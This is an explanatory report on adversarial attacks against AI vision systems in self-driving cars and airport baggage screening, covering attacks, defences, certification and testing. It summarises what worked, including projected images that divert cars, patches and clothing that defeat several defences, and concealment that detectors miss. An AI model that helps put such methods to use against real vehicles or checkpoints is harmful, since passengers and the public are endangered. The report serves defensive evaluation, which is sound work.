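*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two end-to-end driving models that use several kinds of sensor in closed-loop simulations. The simulated attacks added blur, electronic interference or false objects to the camera images but left the other sensors alone. The driving score, which combines progress and safety, fell by up to 99 per cent. Attacks on only some of the frames were enough to cause severe failures. The untouched sensors therefore did not reliably correct the camera errors in these models, contrary to the sceptic's third step.

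A 99 per cent fall in the score shows that the car failed to do its job, but not necessarily that it crashed. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (0.6) and runs a red light (0.7) scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The test route was 1,130 metres long, so a car that stopped safely after 11 metres and stayed there would score about 1. The simulation also covered only one route in one town.

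A car can also cause harm while driving smoothly. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who drives ahead of a self-driving car and shows images on a screen, changing them according to how the car responds. The attacker aims to lead the car to a different destination without a collision, which could endanger a passenger who doesn't know the city.

In simulation, the attack diverted each of two driving models to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. It was harder to maintain on longer routes because the car kept steering back toward its planned path. Across the two models, the attack succeeded in 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one intersection, compared with 20 of 26 on routes with three. Some failures were simulator software crashes, so the success rates might otherwise have been slightly higher. In a separate test of 14 combinations of weather and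 light, the attack failed in two with heavy rain and one with a low sun.

The models received navigation information as well as camera images but still left their routes. Both relied mainly on a single front camera, and in the main tests the attacker had access to the model or a similar one. A few tests on different versions of the same model also succeeded, but attacking an unknown commercial system is much harder. A robotaxi company can also track its cars and contact the passenger when one leaves its route, whereas the simulations had no such monitoring.

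Sun and colleagues also tested the attack indoors on a small model car. The car was set to drive straight, but its steering changed with the images on the vehicle in front. This shows that the images can affect a physical car's steering, but the test did not include diverting the car across a city.

In simulated drives by Teymoorianfard and colleagues, garbled text pushed the newer of the two NVIDIA driving models off its normal path in 48 per cent of cases, less often than the older model. When a drive would have gone wrong even without an attack, the garbled text tended to make the car leave the road or enter the wrong lane sooner. A test that counts only new failures would miss this effect.

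*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) measured how several kinds of attack affect the steering of a small robotic vehicle, with ten runs for each. The table shows the average change in steering, on the vehicle's own scale, and the effect on how many camera frames it processed per second.

| Attack | Change in steering | Change in frame rate |
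|---|---|---|
| Altering the steering commands | 0.72 | Almost none |
| Altering pixels in repeated steps | 0.42 | Down 68.5% |
| Projecting false lane markings | 0.27 | 4% |
| Delaying or dropping camera frames | Less than 0.1 | Down about 75% |

Only the projected markings changed the scene in front of the camera. The other attacks assumed that someone had already broken into the vehicle's computer, and the largest effect came from bypassing the perception model. The pixel attack ran on the vehicle's computer and slowed it down, so the altered pixels may not fully explain the change in steering. The robot had one camera and moved at no more than 2 metres per second, and a change in steering does not necessarily cause a collision. These tests confirm that a false image can affect a physical vehicle's controls, but they provide little evidence of how often a road car would crash.

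### Threats that the algorithm and the operator both miss

At a baggage checkpoint, the sceptic's third step depends mainly on the operator. If every alarm leads to a thorough hand search, a threat gets through only when the algorithm and the operator both miss it:

P(threat passes) = P(algorithm misses it) × P(operator misses it, given no alarm)

The second probability depends on how the operator works. The table uses invented numbers. The algorithm misses 10 per cent of threats in ordinary bags and 70 per cent in bags that contain an object designed to mislead it, like the objects in X-Adv. An operator who searches an image carefully misses 20 per cent of threats.

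| What the operator does when there is no alarm | Threats the operator misses | Threats that pass in ordinary bags | Threats that pass under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the image carefully | 20% | 2% | 14% |
| Searches less carefully | 50% | 5% | 35% |
| Never sees the image | 100% | 10% | 70% |

With ordinary bags, less careful searching lets through only three more threats in every 100, so a routine test might not reveal the problem. Under attack, it lets through 21 more in every 100. A careful operator with no algorithm would miss 20 per cent of threats, so a checkpoint whose operators rely on the alarm could miss more threats under attack than one without the algorithm.

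The numbers for the careful operator depend on the assumption that people and software do not tend to miss the same threats. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares human and machine decisions on 33,819 expert-reviewed security images. Inspectors and the machine caught the same 7,448 threats. The inspectors also caught 339 that the machine missed, and the machine caught 840 that the inspectors missed, which supports keeping both.

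However, the published results omit threats that both the inspectors and the machine missed, which are the ones that would get through. Assuming that the misses were independent gives a rough estimate. The machine missed 339 of the 7,787 threats that the inspectors caught, or 4.4 per cent. If it also missed 4.4 per cent of the threats that the inspectors overlooked, the 840 it caught would be the other 95.6 per cent, leaving about 38 that both missed. The true number would be higher if the same images were difficult for both, for example because a knife lay edge-on in a crowded bag.

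An object designed to fool the software does not necessarily make a knife harder for a person to see. In that respect, an operator is a better safeguard against such an attack than against an image that is difficult for ordinary reasons, but only if they search the image properly.

### Relying on the absence of an alarm

Operators will probably search less carefully when the software raises no alarm. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* describes a visual search model that predicts people will stop looking sooner if an aid reports no threat. Threats are also rare, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that this alone makes screeners less likely to report one.

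Experiments confirm that people often use automated aids poorly. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, participants looked for knives with and without an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. The study extends earlier findings that people with an aid tend to perform worse than they would if they combined its advice with their own judgement in the statistically best way.

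Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested how this depends on the aid's reliability. Eighteen students searched simulated subway baggage with an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Zhou measured how well they separated threats from harmless bags by

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

where H is the detection rate, FA is the false alarm rate and z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. The 90 per cent aid flagged 27 of every 30 threats and 7 of every 70 harmless bags, which gives a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56.

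When the aid labelled each image simply as dangerous or safe, students using it achieved a d′ about 70 per cent higher than the aid alone at the lowest reliability, but only 11 per cent higher at the highest. More information about the aid's confidence does not always help. When the 90 per cent reliable aid also gave less certain warnings, students using it scored a d′ of 1.87, well below the 2.56 the aid achieved alone.

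In a third version, the aid hid every image it judged safe. Students with the 70 per cent aid found this unacceptable, but those with the 90 per cent aid rated this version highest for trust and were willing to let the software clear bags. Even that aid would wrongly clear one in ten threats, and the operator would never see them. With only six students at each reliability level, the study is weak evidence about professional screeners, and most of the differences in trust could be due to chance.

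Operators learn how much to trust a screening aid by using it on ordinary bags, where it may be right nearly all the time. An attack can make the aid much less reliable for one bag without giving the operator any sign that something has changed.

Many airports already have threat image projection, which they could use to measure whether screeners rely too heavily on detection software. It inserts stored images of threats into the X-ray images of real bags, so that screeners encounter threats more often and get feedback on their performance. An airport could insert some of these threats without an alarm and compare how often screeners find them with how often they find flagged ones. If screeners found far fewer of the unflagged threats, even when they were equally easy to see, the airport would know that they were relying too heavily on the software.

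An alarm in the wrong place can also lead a screener to miss a threat elsewhere in the bag. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional airport screeners and analysed the results of 99. The screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives with a simulated aid that marked possible explosives. They missed more knives when the aid marked a harmless area of a bag containing a knife, probably because the mark drew their attention away from the rest of the image.

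This finding complicates the earlier comparison of two versions of X-Adv, because a false box does not always lead to a hand search. In some countries, the operator first checks the marked area on the screen and can clear the bag if that area looks harmless. A false box could then distract the operator from the real threat.

Huegli and colleagues suggest sending every bag with an alarm straight to a further search, or giving screeners clear instructions for checking alarms on screen. The first option takes more staff time, because current explosives detection systems for cabin bags flag 6 to 20 per cent of harmless bags. It also doesn't help when a bag raises no alarm, because finding a threat then still depends on an operator searching the whole image.

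## Defences and what they guarantee

Operators and backup sensors miss some of a model's errors, so developers also try to make the model itself harder to fool. Most of their defences are empirical, meaning they have resisted the attacks researchers have tried so far. A few come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The proof does not cover attacks outside that limit.

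### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers minimise a detector's errors on the worst altered version of each training image:

min_θ E[ max_δ L( D_θ(x + δ), y ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here D_θ is the detector with parameters θ, L is its error, and E is the average over the training images x and their correct answers y. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change δ, within the limit ε, that increases the error most. The developer solves the outer minimum by finding parameters that keep this worst-case error low.

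Finding the exact change to an image that causes the largest error is impractical for a large network, so the training software approximates it with a short search. A stronger search may later find a change that still fools the detector, which is why adversarial training is an empirical defence. Each step of the search takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so ten steps per image make training take roughly 11 times as much computing, though the finished detector runs as fast as before.

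Adversarial training can also reduce ordinary accuracy. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) tested an SSD detector on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object. Adversarial training raised the detector's mAP under a strong hiding attack from 0.9 to 33.1, but lowered its mAP on unaltered photographs from 78.7 to 64.1. A vehicle with such a detector would be less accurate whenever it was not under attack. The loss is not inevitable, since training on X-Adv's objects did not make a baggage detector worse on ordinary bags.

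Attackers can also design a new attack against the retrained model. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes several rounds of attack and retraining on the YOLOv10 detector. Detectors from later rounds were stronger, but each recovered only part of its accuracy against the next round of patches.

Lébé and colleagues, whose team includes researchers from the train maker Alstom and the French railway company SNCF, tried a defence that needs no examples of attacks. They built the network so that a small change to the image can move its output only so far:

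‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ K·‖δ‖

where g is the network and K is a fixed number. On road images from a collection called KITTI, this detector's mAP was 76.8 without an attack and 75.9 under a hiding attack. An ordinary SSD scored 79.8 and 32.7. On the more varied Pascal VOC photographs, however, the constrained detector scored only 56.6 without an attack, and it took about twice as long to train. The inequality does not yet give a certificate for detection. The team left the part of the network that positions the boxes unconstrained, and later steps such as non-maximum suppression are hard to include in a proof.

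### Certified robustness through random noise

Randomised smoothing can give an image classifier a certificate. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than R can alter this result, where

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

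- σ is the strength of the noise (its standard deviation).
- pA is the probability of the most common label under noise, and pB is the probability of the second most common.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a bell curve.
- R is a distance between images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

The proof uses the fact that a small change to the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new distributions of copies still overlap, so the share of copies given each label cannot change much. In the worst case, a change of size r lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by the same amount. R is the value of r at which the two become equal.

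Suppose σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. For a change of size 0.3, pA could fall no lower than 0.75 and pB could rise no higher than 0.25, so the label would stay the same.

More noise gives a larger radius if the probabilities stay the same, but they usually get worse because noisy images are harder to classify. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that smoothing seriously reduces ordinary accuracy on large collections such as ImageNet. The software estimates the probabilities by running the classifier on many noisy copies of the image, often thousands, which is slow. Because these are estimates, the certificate holds with high statistical confidence, not certainty. A certificate can also cover a wrong label, for example if the classifier confidently mistakes a knife for a pen.

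### Why a pixel limit does not cover a sticker

A 300 by 300 pixel image with three colour values per pixel contains 270,000 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.64 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about 0.0012, or a third of one brightness level on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

A sticker that covers 1 per cent of this image covers 2,700 values. If it changes each of them by 0.5, the size of the change is 0.5 × √2,700, or about 26. This is 40 times the certified radius, so the certificate gives no information about whether the sticker would fool the model. An object added to a bag also falls outside the certified radius, because its shadow changes thousands of values by large amounts.

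Developers could not solve this just by certifying a much larger radius. A stop sign that fills 1 per cent of the image also covers 2,700 values, so painting it out might change the image by about as much as the sticker does. A classifier certified against every change of that size would have to give the same answer with and without the sign.

### Certificates for patches

A patch certificate covers any change an attacker makes within a limited area of the image. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov et al., 2022) still appears to be the leading method of this kind for object detectors. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides, for 120 runs in all. A patch that lies entirely in the blank part cannot affect that run. ObjectSeeker then merges the boxes from these runs with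 those from the full image.

To certify an object, the researchers check every possible position of the patch for a run that blanks out the whole patch but still finds the object. If every position has such a run, no patch of that size can hide the object, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The table shows the share of objects that passed this test against one square patch covering 1 per cent of the image.

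| Position of the patch | KITTI road images | Pascal VOC photographs | Pascal VOC, averaged over stricter requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 82.3% | 58.9% | 34.5% |
| Close to the object | 48.9% | 46.7% | 25.7% |
| On the object | 10.3% | 18.0% | 4.4% |

In the first two columns of results, an object counts as found if a box with the right label covers any part of it. The last column averages the results over a range of requirements, from the box touching the object to the box covering all of it. An earlier method, DetectorGuard, certified only 24.2, 8.3 and 0.7 per cent of the KITTI objects and did not guarantee their labels. The new method had little effect on ordinary accuracy, and average precision on KITTI fell from 93.2 to 92.9.

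The guarantee is weakest against the attacks most common in research on vehicles. Patterned shirts and stickers on signs put the attack on the object itself, and the method certified about one road object in ten against patches placed there. A car wrap covers far more than 1 per cent of a nearby camera's image. The method may work better for baggage, because X-Adv's objects lie beside the prohibited item, but Xiang and colleagues tested only camera images.

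A smuggler could also pack several objects. Against two patches of half the size, the method protected 51.7, 24.6 and 5.1 per cent of objects in 200 Pascal VOC photographs. The researchers checked only one in 2,500 combinations of positions, so these figures are estimates, not guarantees.

All these runs take computing power. With fewer lines, smaller images and eight graphics cards, the method needed 40 milliseconds per image, fast enough to process 25 frames a second. A baggage scanner could run this method more easily than a car could, because it has several seconds for each bag.

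Newer certificates mostly apply to classifiers, not detectors. Earlier methods that blank out parts of the image can certify a clean image in advance, but in use it is not known whether an incoming image already contains a patch. MRCert addresses this problem. On ImageNet with a patch size of 16 pixels, it could certify the recovered label for 35.1 per cent of attacked images, while the leading earlier method could certify none. The proof covers only images that are clean or contain one patch within the stated limit.

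Other certificates guarantee a warning instead of a correct answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that flags every harmful patched version of a certified image. This might suit a checkpoint better than a moving car, because checkpoint staff can open a suspicious bag.

Empirical defences can still outperform certified ones in a particular test. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked one detector with a single patch that hides people. The detector's average precision was 32 without a defence, 69 with ObjectSeeker and 87 with an empirical defence called NutNet. NutNet's score applies only to that attack, whereas ObjectSeeker's proof covers fewer objects but holds for every patch within its limit.

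### Detecting an attack

An attack detector leaves the main model unchanged and raises an alarm when the input looks tampered with. In February 2026, Sahu and colleagues presented one called AD² for end-to-end driving systems. It compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, and each frame with the one before. It labels the current images as clean or as showing one of the three attacks from the team's driving simulations (blur, interference or false objects).

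The team trained AD² on 11,210 pairs of frames from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 pairs from another. It made no errors on the 2,670 attacked pairs or the 1,780 clean ones. A competing detector, CyberDet, wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of the clean pairs, which at 20 frames a second would be 1,800 false alarms an hour. If the 1,780 clean pairs were independent, AD²'s perfect score would still be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17 per cent, or about 120 an hour.

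The test also used the same three attacks as the training. Methods that looked for anything unusual, without learning particular attacks, caught all the blurred images but could not reliably separate the other two attacks from clean images. AD² might therefore miss an unfamiliar attack. It might also miss a sticker, which looks consistent across cameras and frames.

A vehicle could ignore isolated alarms and respond only to several in a row, but an attacker could evade this rule by spacing out the altered frames. Sahu and colleagues found that blurring every eleventh frame, or about two a second, cut one driving model's score from 100 to 36. If the vehicle instead responded to any two alarms within a second, CyberDet's false alarms alone would trigger a response in about 9 per cent of seconds, assuming they were independent.

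Another approach is to find the patch and remove it before the main detector runs. In tests by Zheng and colleagues on 11 detectors, hiding attacks reduced the average precision for people to 31. A defence called NutNet raised it to 77 and took 71 milliseconds per image. Another, PAD, did almost as well but took about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a moving car. In tests with printed patches, PAD also tended to mistake people for patches, which led to further detection errors. A defence that blanks out a pedestrian could cause the detector to miss them.

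### When the attacker knows the defence

Testing a defence against existing attacks shows only that it stops attackers who do not know about it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and searches for a pattern that still works after the defence has acted. Researchers need to test against adaptive attacks because real attackers may buy the product, read about it or work out how it behaves.

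In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Feature Norm Clipping, a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network because patches tend to produce them. Against patches of the usual size, the defended detector's average precision for people stayed above 53, compared with 37 for an undefended one. When the researchers made the patches up to 1.5 times as wide, the score stayed above 60 against patches designed without knowledge of the defence. But against the largest adaptive patches, which were designed with the defence in mind, the defended detector did no better than an undefended one.

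The team next designed one shirt and pair of trousers to defeat nine defences at once. They filmed two people turning around in the clothes. The undefended detector failed to find the wearer in 96 per cent of frames, and each of the nine defended ones failed in more than 64 per cent. One of the nine had received adversarial training, but only against changes of up to four brightness levels out of 255, a limit that bright clothing far exceeds.

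Even adaptive tests can be too easy. Zheng and colleagues judged a defence called Jedi to be relatively resistant to adaptive patches, yet the clothes defeated it and eight other defences. They also found PAD hard to attack because its complexity makes the necessary calculations difficult. This difficulty is weaker evidence than a proof, because another attacker might find an easier way to do the calculations or use trial and error instead.

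### Searches, stops and remote help

Operators can also limit the harm from a fooled model without changing the model. A car can stop or call for help, but only if it first detects that something is wrong. A random bag search doesn't depend on such a warning, so it can find a threat even if the software and the screener have both cleared the bag.

Suppose an attack gets 14 per cent of threats past both the software and a careful operator. If staff then search a random 5 per cent of cleared bags by hand and find every threat in them, the figure falls only to 13.3 per cent. However, random searches make it riskier to develop an attack by trial and error. Someone who makes ten practice runs with a real prohibited item has a 40 per cent chance of being searched at least once. The searches also give the airport an independent sample of what its software misses.

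At an airport with 10,000 cleared bags a day, searching a random 5 per cent at three minutes each would take 25 hours of staff time. An attacker could send through harmless bags that set off false alarms, hoping that busy staff would skip the random searches. The airport can reduce this risk by reserving staff for the random searches and having a computer choose the bags.

Sahu and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could stop safely or switch to a simple backup controller when a detector reports an attack, though they have not tested either response. Their simulations give some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of caution. One of their two driving models had a separate safety controller and generally performed better under attack. With strong false objects in every frame, it scored 50, compared with 5 for the other model. But it drove slowly and made unnecessary stops, and without any attack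 it ran out of time after 74 per cent of the route. It finished in most of the attacked runs, so these results, each from a single run, may partly reflect chance.

A cautious car is easier to stop, which helps an attacker who only wants to block traffic. People in San Francisco and Denver have done this with traffic cones. An attack detector could add another way to stop a car, since the attacker would only have to set off the alarm. A car that stops in a live lane may also be hit from behind, so it should leave the lane first if it can still steer safely.

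Remote staff can shorten unnecessary stops. A person looking at the camera image can usually recognise a stop sign despite stickers, and can tell a prank from a real road closure. But remote help is too slow to prevent a crash that is seconds away, and it can't protect a pedestrian the car has failed to detect if the car never asks for help.

An attacker could overload this service by stopping many cars at once. If 20 remote workers each needed one minute per car and 200 cars stopped together, the last passengers would wait ten minutes. The company could keep more staff on duty than it normally needs, which costs money every day, or let cars resolve simple cases themselves, which again relies on the software the attacker is trying to fool.

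## What tests show about an opponent who adapts

After choosing its defences, an airport or robotaxi company has to find out how often an attack gets past them. Testers usually run many trials and count the failures. This works well for accidents and ordinary threats, but an attacker can look for cases that the testers left out.

### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose that a detector finds the threat in every one of n test bags. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers work out the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

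(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a miss, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, because a detector that missed 1 per cent of threats would detect every threat in 300 trials only about one time in 20. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent therefore takes 3,000 trials without a miss. A single miss raises the 3 to about 4.7, so one miss in 300 trials raises the limit to 1.6 per cent.

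For small numbers of trials, the exact formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n) is better. When Wang and colleagues saw no stop-sign violations in ten simulated runs, the true violation rate for that attack at that speed could have been as high as 26 per cent. An altered sign that failed in all three runs with a commercial car might work on up to 63 per cent of approaches.

### The average threat and the chosen threat

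The rule assumes that the test threats are a random sample of those the detector will face. Testers measure an average over the kinds of threat in their collection:

average miss rate = Σ wᵢmᵢ

Here mᵢ is the miss rate for threats of kind i, and wᵢ is that kind's share of the test. An attacker who knows the miss rates picks the kind with the highest rate. Suppose a detector always finds 99 kinds of threat and always misses the hundredth. If all kinds are equally common in the test, the average miss rate is 1 per cent, but the informed attacker succeeds every time. If the hundredth kind is missing from the collection, running more trials will not reveal the problem. X-Adv's objects were a threat of this sort for detectors trained only on ordinary bags.

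The attacker still has to find the one kind of bag in a hundred that the detector misses. An attacker who can learn only by sending bags through the checkpoint has a 99 per cent chance of being caught on the first guess, but one with a copy of the detector can try all hundred kinds in private. A miss rate therefore means little unless the testers also report how hard they searched for weak points.

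Counting bags can also exaggerate the evidence. If one team designs an object and scans it 300 times, it has precisely tested only one idea. To learn about attackers in general, testers have to count teams instead of bags. If ten independent teams each spend a month on the problem and all fail, up to 26 per cent of similar teams might still succeed. That figure would fall to 1 per cent only if 300 teams all failed, so testing alone is unlikely to prove that a system resists nearly all skilled attackers.

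### How laboratories measure detection and false alarms

In the early 1990s, consultants to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote a protocol for testing automated explosives detectors, which the National Research Council published. Testers run bags with and without threats through the machine to estimate its detection rate, its false alarm rate and how many bags it can process. If the machine detects threats in 270 of the 300 bags that contain them and flags 50 of 1,000 harmless bags, sampling error alone gives a range of about 86 to 93 per cent for its detection rate and 3.7 to 6.5 per cent for its false alarm rate.

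The protocol is also meant to keep the manufacturer from influencing the result. The manufacturer may study the test bags beforehand and set the alarm threshold, but cannot change the threshold once testing starts. The testers do not reveal how often threats will appear or where they will be. People chosen by the FAA operate the machine, and an independent observer looks for sources of bias.

The choice of harmless bags in a test matters as much as the choice of threats. Tourists pack differently from business travellers, and packing also varies by destination, so a false alarm rate measured at one airport in winter may not hold at another in summer.

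Even this early protocol made some allowance for an opponent. The FAA was to describe likely countermeasures before the test. If a machine proved sensitive to a threat's position, the FAA was also to consider more tests in the least favourable positions, which moves from the average case towards the worst one. But testers who settle on the countermeasures in advance cannot design new ones to exploit the weaknesses of the machine they are testing.

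### The European tests for prohibited items

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), which has 44 member states, coordinates laboratory tests of security equipment. According to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*, the TSA joined the programme in June 2025. A Common Testing Methodology for each category of equipment sets out how laboratories must test it, so that a test in France gives the same result as one in Germany.

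The methodology for testing automated prohibited-item detection covers software that searches images of cabin baggage. ECAC's *Technical Task Force discusses testing methodology for prohibited item detection* (2022) describes how it applies to scanners that already detect explosives. ECAC gave the work to five test centres in February 2023, according to its *CEP implements testing of APIDS and EVD* (2023). Isaac-Medina and colleagues call the methodology possibly the first internationally recognised performance standard for any object detection algorithm.

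The required detection rates are confidential, but ECAC (2025) explains the general procedure in its answers to common questions. A full test of new equipment has three phases:

- A scoping test is a smaller version of the main test, which shows whether the equipment is likely to pass.
- A detailed statistical test determines whether it meets the standard.
- An exploratory test measures other useful qualities, which do not count towards passing.

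The closest thing to a countermeasure in ECAC's public answers is a test with partial shielding, which is part of the exploratory phase for one class of explosives detector. The machine can pass regardless of the result. The answers also list the measures that laboratories discuss with makers of seven kinds of equipment, but prohibited-item detection is not one of the seven. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the methodology for prohibited-item detection includes objects designed to mislead the software.

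A manufacturer that changes only the detection software can ask for a simulator re-test, in which the laboratory runs the new algorithm on raw data recorded during an earlier full test of identical hardware. The re-test is quick, and it is fair because the old and new algorithms process the same bags. But it cannot be an adaptive test, because the laboratory recorded the bags before the new algorithm existed, so none contains an object designed to defeat it. If the new version found more ordinary knives than the old one but was also easier to fool, the re-test would show only the improvement.

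A laboratory could add an adversarial phase to its existing test. Its staff would examine each new algorithm, design objects to defeat it and scan them on the physical machine. This would cost far more than running the algorithm on stored data, and the results would apply only to the version tested.

ECAC limits each result to the exact configuration tested. Its July 2026 list includes prohibited-item detection software from two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, that meets Standard 1 (ECAC, 2026). The entries specify the algorithm version, the scanner and the trays. However, a result has no expiry date and stays on the list until the standard becomes obsolete, even if attackers have had years to study the product.

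A failure is more serious when an airport relies on the software alone. The listed Smiths Detection product is meant to let operators skip routine image review, according to Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*. Passenger Terminal Today reports that the Dutch authorities tested the company's software against the European standard and additional national requirements.

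### Why public image collections mislead

Buyers have little to compare beyond the detection and false alarm rates that suppliers report. The *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), by the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications (CASRA) in Zurich, surveyed ten suppliers of software that detects prohibited items. Those that disclosed figures reported detection rates above 80 per cent for almost all kinds of item, and often above 90, with false alarm rates from almost zero to 10 per cent. CASRA warned that the figures are not comparable, because each supplier had used its own set of items.

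Researchers avoid that problem by testing on shared public collections, but these have other flaws. Isaac-Medina and colleagues, at Durham University, examined three of the most popular and ran six detectors on each. They found that the prohibited items in the training and test images had similar sizes, shapes and positions. A detector can therefore score well by learning patterns specific to one collection, which a smuggler has no reason to follow when packing.

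In all three collections, the items the detectors missed were typically smaller than the rest. An attacker can exploit this pattern, which an average over all items hides.

One of the collections, PIDray, divides its test images into "easy", "hard" and "hidden". The hard images contain two or more prohibited items, and in the hidden ones someone deliberately concealed an item in the bag. The best detector's mAP was 91 on the easy images, 90 on the hard ones and 77 on the hidden ones. The weakest detector's mAP fell from 84 on the easy images to 57 on the hidden ones. Deliberate concealment mattered much more than the number of items, even though the people who packed the bags were not trying to evade any particular detector.

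Averaging over categories can also hide poor performance on dangerous items. The best detector's average precision on the easy images was 99 for wrenches and 51 for guns. Both count equally towards its mAP of 91, although a missed gun is far more serious. The same detector scored higher for guns in the hidden images, at 76, so the labels evidently do not measure difficulty in the same way for every kind of item.

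A detector can also seem more reliable than it is when dangerous bags make up a large share of the test images. The full SIXray collection has about 118 images without a prohibited item for every image with one. Isaac-Medina and colleagues tested on a commonly used subset that has only ten. If a detector found 90 per cent of threats and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless bags, 64 per cent of its alarms would be correct on the subset, but only 13 per cent on the full collection.

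### Covert tests at checkpoints

In a covert test, undercover staff try to carry a prohibited item through a working checkpoint. The test measures the checkpoint as a whole, because the item gets through only if the machines, officers and procedures all fail to stop it.

In June 2015, ABC News reported a leaked finding that undercover testers from Homeland Security had taken mock explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate of 96 per cent. With only 70 attempts, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 88 to 99 per cent, and even 88 per cent is alarming. John Roth, then the department's inspector general, told a House subcommittee that failures in covert tests had not surprised the TSA because its own tests showed similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

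The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017. The official failure rate was kept secret, but an unnamed source told ABC News that 80 per cent was "in the ballpark", according to The Blaze's *TSA screeners failed to detect most test weapons in undercover operation* (2017). The apparent fall from 96 to 80 per cent is weak evidence of progress, because the second figure is a rough guess and the testers may have used different items and methods.

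Covert tests can also go wrong. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, examined two TSA offices that ran such tests. One chose its scenarios using the agency's assessment of likely threats. The other relied largely on professional judgement and could not ensure that its results were sound. GAO analysed 12,000 of the second office's tests from a single year. That many tests would keep the sampling error in a failure rate within one percentage point, but would not correct a bias caused, for example, by officers recognising the testers.

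Staff can be warned about covert tests. According to Defense Daily, the inspector general found in a 2009 report that an internal TSA message had described undercover testers and their methods to staff. An official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general that the tests were no longer secret.

The GAO auditors also checked what happened after a test revealed a weakness. Since 2015, one of the offices had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new agency-wide process for fixing them. By September 2018, the agency had formally resolved none of them, and it had sometimes taken up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible.

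The latest published account, CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, describes a classified inspector general's report of 1 November 2025. It says undercover tests exposed serious weaknesses at airports nationwide, and that investigators asked whether a recent change in procedure had outpaced the screening technology. No failure rate is public. The Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. In March 2026 the inspector general wrote that the TSA had still not provided the required response, although the former homeland security secretary had told lawmakers that it had carried out every recommendation.

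In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,184 covert tests at a European airport from 2015 to 2019, in which screeners found 79 per cent of the items. The airport's quality team had graded each test by difficulty. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that an average screener at one of the checkpoints would find a gun about 82 per cent of the time in the easiest tests and 35 per cent in the hardest. An attacker would try to make the weapon as hard to find as in the hardest tests. The quality team reviewed the grades after each test, knowing the outcome, so it may have rated some tests as harder because the screener had failed.

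Screeners did better on the threat images that the airport projected into real bags than in the covert tests. Their average score on the projected images also rose over the four years. They may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only some of them each year. With any fixed collection of test threats, there is a risk that the people or software being tested will learn to recognise the examples.

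None of the published covert test results show how the AI itself performed. The machines at the European airport had no automatic explosives detection, and the US findings do not separate software errors from human ones or show whether any tester tried to mislead the software.

### Weapons scanners in the New York subway

Evolv, a US company, makes scanners that use AI to detect weapons as people walk through without stopping. New York's police tried them at 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024. The city reported 2,749 scans in a month, which found 12 knives and no guns and raised 118 false alarms.

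The false alarm rate was 4.3 per cent, and only about one alarm in 11 was for a knife. At that rate, a station entrance with 10,000 passengers a day would produce about 430 false alarms a day. The trial gives no detection rate, because nobody knows how many weapons passed through without an alarm. Finding no guns could mean that nobody carried one or that the scanners missed them. The police could have measured the detection rate by sending undercover officers through with test weapons, as in covert tests at airports.

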